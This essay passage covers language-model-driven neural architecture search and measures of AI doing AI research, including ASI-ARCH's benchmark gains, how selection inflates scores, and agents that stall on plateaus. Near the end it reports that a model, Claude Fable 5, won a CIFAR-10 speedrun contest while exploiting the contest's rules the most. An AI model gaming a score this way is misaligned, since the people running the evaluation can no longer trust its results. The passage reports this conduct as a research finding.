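Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and kept 105 that beat both DeltaNet and its successor, Gated DeltaNet. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the candidates took about $10^{21}$ FLOP, roughly as much as one AmoebaNet search. This excludes the computation used by the language models that wrote and judged the designs.

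The final test measured accuracy on 14 benchmarks. Eight had guided the search and six were new. The table gives DeltaNet's average accuracy and the other designs' differences from it in percentage points.

| Design with 1.3 billion weights | 8 benchmarks from the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Gated DeltaNet | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
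| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| Average of the five ASI-ARCH designs | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

The best design gained nearly three times as much as Mamba2, the strongest hand-designed competitor in the comparison. On the new benchmarks, the best design's gain shrank from 1.52 points to 0.25. The search may have adapted to the benchmarks it used, or the new benchmarks may be less sensitive to improvements of this kind. The second explanation would also account for the result for Mamba2, which the search did not design and which also lost its advantage on the new benchmarks.

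In the comparison, every model trained on the same amount of text, but not for the same amount of time. The five designs trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. In the time they took, DeltaNet could have processed 21 to 48% more text. This is a serious drawback, because the main reason to use linear attention is to save computation.

All five designs send information along several parallel paths and use learned gates to control how much each path contributes. The best one gives each path its own gate, so several can stay open at once. Gates and convolutions, the most common components among the 105 selected designs, were familiar from earlier networks. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the sources of the design ideas. It attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to originality. Among the 105 selected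 designs, it attributed a larger share to experiments (44.8%) and a smaller share to originality (6.6%).

The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that more computation reliably produces more discoveries. But the criterion for success stayed the same throughout, so a process that met it about once in 17 attempts and never improved would also produce a linear trend.

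### How selection inflates a score

Choosing the best of many noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 150 designs are all exactly as good as DeltaNet, and chance in training and testing shifts each score by about 0.5 points, one standard deviation. The best of $n$ such scores will on average exceed the true value by about

$$0.5\times\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-0.375}{n+0.25}\right),$$

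where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of results into the number of standard deviations that marks it off. For 150 designs this is 0.5 × 2.64, or 1.3 points. A search that had found nothing could therefore report a larger gain than ASI-ARCH's 0.97.

The figure of 0.5 is an assumption, because the comparison has no error bars, but it is plausible. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on BoolQ, a single test of yes-or-no questions.

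The standard remedy for designs that win by luck is to train and test them again, which on average removes their false advantage. Of the 105 designs that ASI-ARCH retested, the one with the highest benchmark score at 20 million weights scored about average at 340 million, and the highest scorer at 340 million had been below average at 20 million. The eventual winner's lead over DeltaNet shrank from 2.86 points at 340 million weights to 1.44 at 1.3 billion, on the seven benchmarks common to both stages.

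Retesting at 1.3 billion weights therefore removes most of the inflation, but some remains in the headline figure, since it belongs to the best of five. With the same noise, the best of five worthless designs would look about 0.6 points better than DeltaNet. The average of the five, a gain of 0.56, avoids this problem. It is still uncertain, because all five gains depend on one score for DeltaNet. Noise in that score and in the other five gives the average a standard error of

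$$0.5\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}\approx0.55,$$

about as large as the gain itself.

Perplexity is better evidence here, because it depends on every word in a text rather than on a limited set of answers. On Wikipedia text, all five ASI-ARCH designs had lower perplexity (15.77 to 16.65) than the three hand-designed models (16.66 to 17.00). ASI-ARCH probably found real improvements, but they are small and make training slower.

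### Does the language model beat random search and tuning?

ASI-ARCH did better than OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system that used the same language model and the same number of attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architectures, because a language model that edits training code can also change the learning rate or batch size, and such tuning may account for the gains.

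Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, separated the effects of layout and training settings in 3,106 training runs with autoresearch. One agent, which used GPT-5.4, could change both, while a second could change only the settings. A random search varied features such as depth, width and the number of attention heads, with the settings fixed. Each run of a search tried about 100 versions of a small transformer with 8.6 million weights, training each version for five minutes.

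The models learned to predict English text, proteins, or SMILES strings, which describe molecules in letters and symbols. The gains below are in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error.

| Data | Gain of the full agent | Share from tuning alone | Share from layout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.010 | 151% | −51% |
| Proteins | 0.010 | 6% | 94% |
| English text | 0.030 | 19% | 81% |

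On molecules, the agent that could only tune settings did better than the agent that could also change the layout, which is why tuning's share of the gain exceeds 100%. The standard layout was probably good enough already, so experiments with new ones wasted the budget. On English text, layout changes produced most of the gain. On proteins, the results were too close to separate the effect of tuning from that of layout changes.

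The full agent searched more efficiently than random search on molecules. On English text, its advantage was not statistically significant, although it could adjust the settings and random search could not. With only three to five runs of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Wijaya also trained 20 layouts on molecules for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order, so the short test often ranked similar layouts wrongly.

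The agent settled on different layouts for the three kinds of data, but each of its 41 useful changes worked almost as well on the other two kinds. The differences between the layouts therefore seem to reflect what the agent happened to try first. Several of the changes, such as gates in the feed-forward layers, were already common in language models.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and programming tasks. These systems also tuned numerical settings more often than they made any other kind of edit. Structural changes were more likely to raise the score but much less common. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the system added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

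The researchers took 15 programs from partway through a run and compared brief automated tuning with the rest of the evolutionary search. In 13 cases, tuning with 24 evaluations matched or beat the run's final result. None of the tasks involved network design, but the same test would suit systems such as ASI-ARCH. If a tuned early design performs as well as the final one, the later generations have contributed little new structure.

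### Plateaus and ways past them

Language models often make rapid progress and then stall. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model design a network and then define a search space around it. The model divided its design into up to 20 slots and wrote up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional evolutionary search then looked for the best combination. Each stage could evaluate at most 160 networks.

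The complete system beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks. The researchers repeated six tasks ten times, and the second stage brought a significant improvement on three of them:

| Task | Error after the language model's search | Error after conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| Tiled images | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Outcomes of chess games | 36.6% | 34.6% |

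On the other three tasks, average errors rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The repetitions also show that single runs can mislead. Conventional search cut the error on spherical images by 6.4 percentage points in the run behind the main results, but by only 2.2 on average.

Within the slots, random search did about as well as evolution, just as in the human-made search spaces of 2019. The results depended on which alternatives the language model had supplied. In a task about fluid flow, one model gave every alternative for a crucial layer the same basic structure, so the search had nothing useful to choose. Another model included a different structure, and the search improved the design by choosing it. A language model can therefore define the search space in place of a person, but the search still can't find structures that the model leaves out.

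A much longer experiment reached the same kind of plateau. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent improve an image classifier for ten weeks, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The network could use attention across feature channels but not across parts of the image. The agent tested about a hundred ideas, one at a time, and kept a change only if accuracy rose.

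On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved by 26.9 percentage points. The first idea, adding a feed-forward network to each attention block as in the original 2017 transformer, accounted for 21.4 of them. After 12 more experiments the agent reached a plateau, where only 6 of 29 ideas helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers and allowed it to change the code more freely. The share of its ideas that altered the code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results do not show which change helped.

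During a later plateau, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation. It never returned to a design it had abandoned, and after a bold idea failed it went back to cautious ones. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule that every change had to bring an immediate improvement. A person working under that rule would also have little reason to be bold.

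### Growth from an empty start

Both of these projects gave the search something to build on. Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, started without any network and let language models write the first one. Their system stores every design in a family tree. To decide which branch to develop, it averages the best results in each branch:

$$V=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_{[i]}$$

Here $r_{[1]}$ is the highest score in the branch, $r_{[2]}$ is the next highest, and so on, and $k$ is a fixed fraction of the number of designs in the branch. Suppose one branch has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 and another has four scores of 0.6. If $k$ covers half of each branch, the first branch has a value of 0.85 and the second 0.6. With a plain average, the second would rank higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, and the system would abandon the branch with the two best designs. The system can also return to an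 older branch if a newer one does poorly.

Yu and colleagues compared four strategies on CIFAR-10, each with three runs of 100 designs. The figures are the average accuracy of the best design per run:

- independent proposals by the language model: 96.71%
- always continuing from the best new design: 96.77%
- choosing branches by their average score: 96.32%
- choosing branches by their best scores: 97.25%

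The language model did quite well without selection, and the wrong kind of selection could make the results worse. EvoTreeNAD's half-point advantage was consistent, since each of its three runs beat every run of the other strategies.

Longer runs produced a network with an error of 2.05% (±0.06) and 7.03 million weights. ProxylessNAS, from 2019, had reached 2.08% with 5.7 million, so the new system matched a seven-year-old result but did not clearly beat it. The search used far less computation than the early ones, taking 0.63 GPU-days against 3,150 for AmoebaNet. Unlike biological evolution, though, it did not start from zero. The researchers hid the names of the datasets, but the language models had presumably read a good deal about image classifiers.

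### Measures of AI doing AI research

Designing network layouts is only one part of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. It gave 20 models eight unpublished problems, such as selecting training data. Each model described the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one GPU. The models were compared with the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts, at least two of whom tried each problem under the same conditions.

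The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It did so at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The models' final results, regardless of how much computation they used, have improved far more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models' ability to reach a good result quickly is therefore improving much faster than their ability to find an outstanding one. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

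Agents did poorly in a test of less structured research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for the language model and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

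The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were similar to those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for reviews and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. None of the reviews recommended acceptance. Both agents stopped with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in a similar way. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have biased them.

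These findings are compatible with TasteVal's. A model can choose experiments efficiently when each one returns a reliable score and still misjudge which idea deserves more work or when a question is settled. Model age may also explain part of the difference, since the two failed papers came from models older than Opus 5.5.

Another problem with a clear score is that a model can look for loopholes in it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which models try to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 came first but, as the title indicates, it also exploited the rules the most.

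AI companies already use models for parts of this work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol further train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder also reports Anthropic's view that Claude can now handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

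### Could such a system invent a new paradigm?

A new paradigm would replace a central part of current designs, as the transformer did when it removed recurrence. ASI-ARCH's instructions did not allow this. They ruled out full attention, so the original transformer would have failed the check. People could write broader instructions, but the broader search would also produce more failures.

The outer loop also has to recognise a better paradigm from a small experiment, which may not show an advantage that grows with scale. Safdar and Saadeldin saw results reverse even between small image tasks. Some training settings that harmed a network with 5.8 million weights helped one with 22 million on a harder dataset, and the agent retested them only after a person told it to. A loop that keeps only changes that help immediately would also discard an idea that needs several further changes before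 it works.

This obstacle may be smaller than it looks. The transformer did not need an enormous model to beat the best translation systems in 2017, and the training run took roughly a fiftieth of the computation that ASI-ARCH used to train its candidates. A search that produced an equally good idea today could have enough computation to test it properly, as long as some part of the search recognised that the idea deserved a longer test than the others.

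The other doubt is whether language models would have the idea at all. ASI-ARCH's best designs contained little that its classifier labelled original, and Safdar and Saadeldin found that their agent selected and adapted published ideas rather than inventing mechanisms. But the transformer also partly recombined existing ideas. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the bold step was to remove the recurrence. Language models have also produced new mathematics, but a computer can check a finished proof, and researchers have no comparable way to check whether a strange design will be worth scaling up.

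One possible test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2017, give it a budget like ASI-ARCH's, and see whether it arrives at something like the transformer. Current models are unsuitable for this test because their training data already includes descriptions of the transformer.
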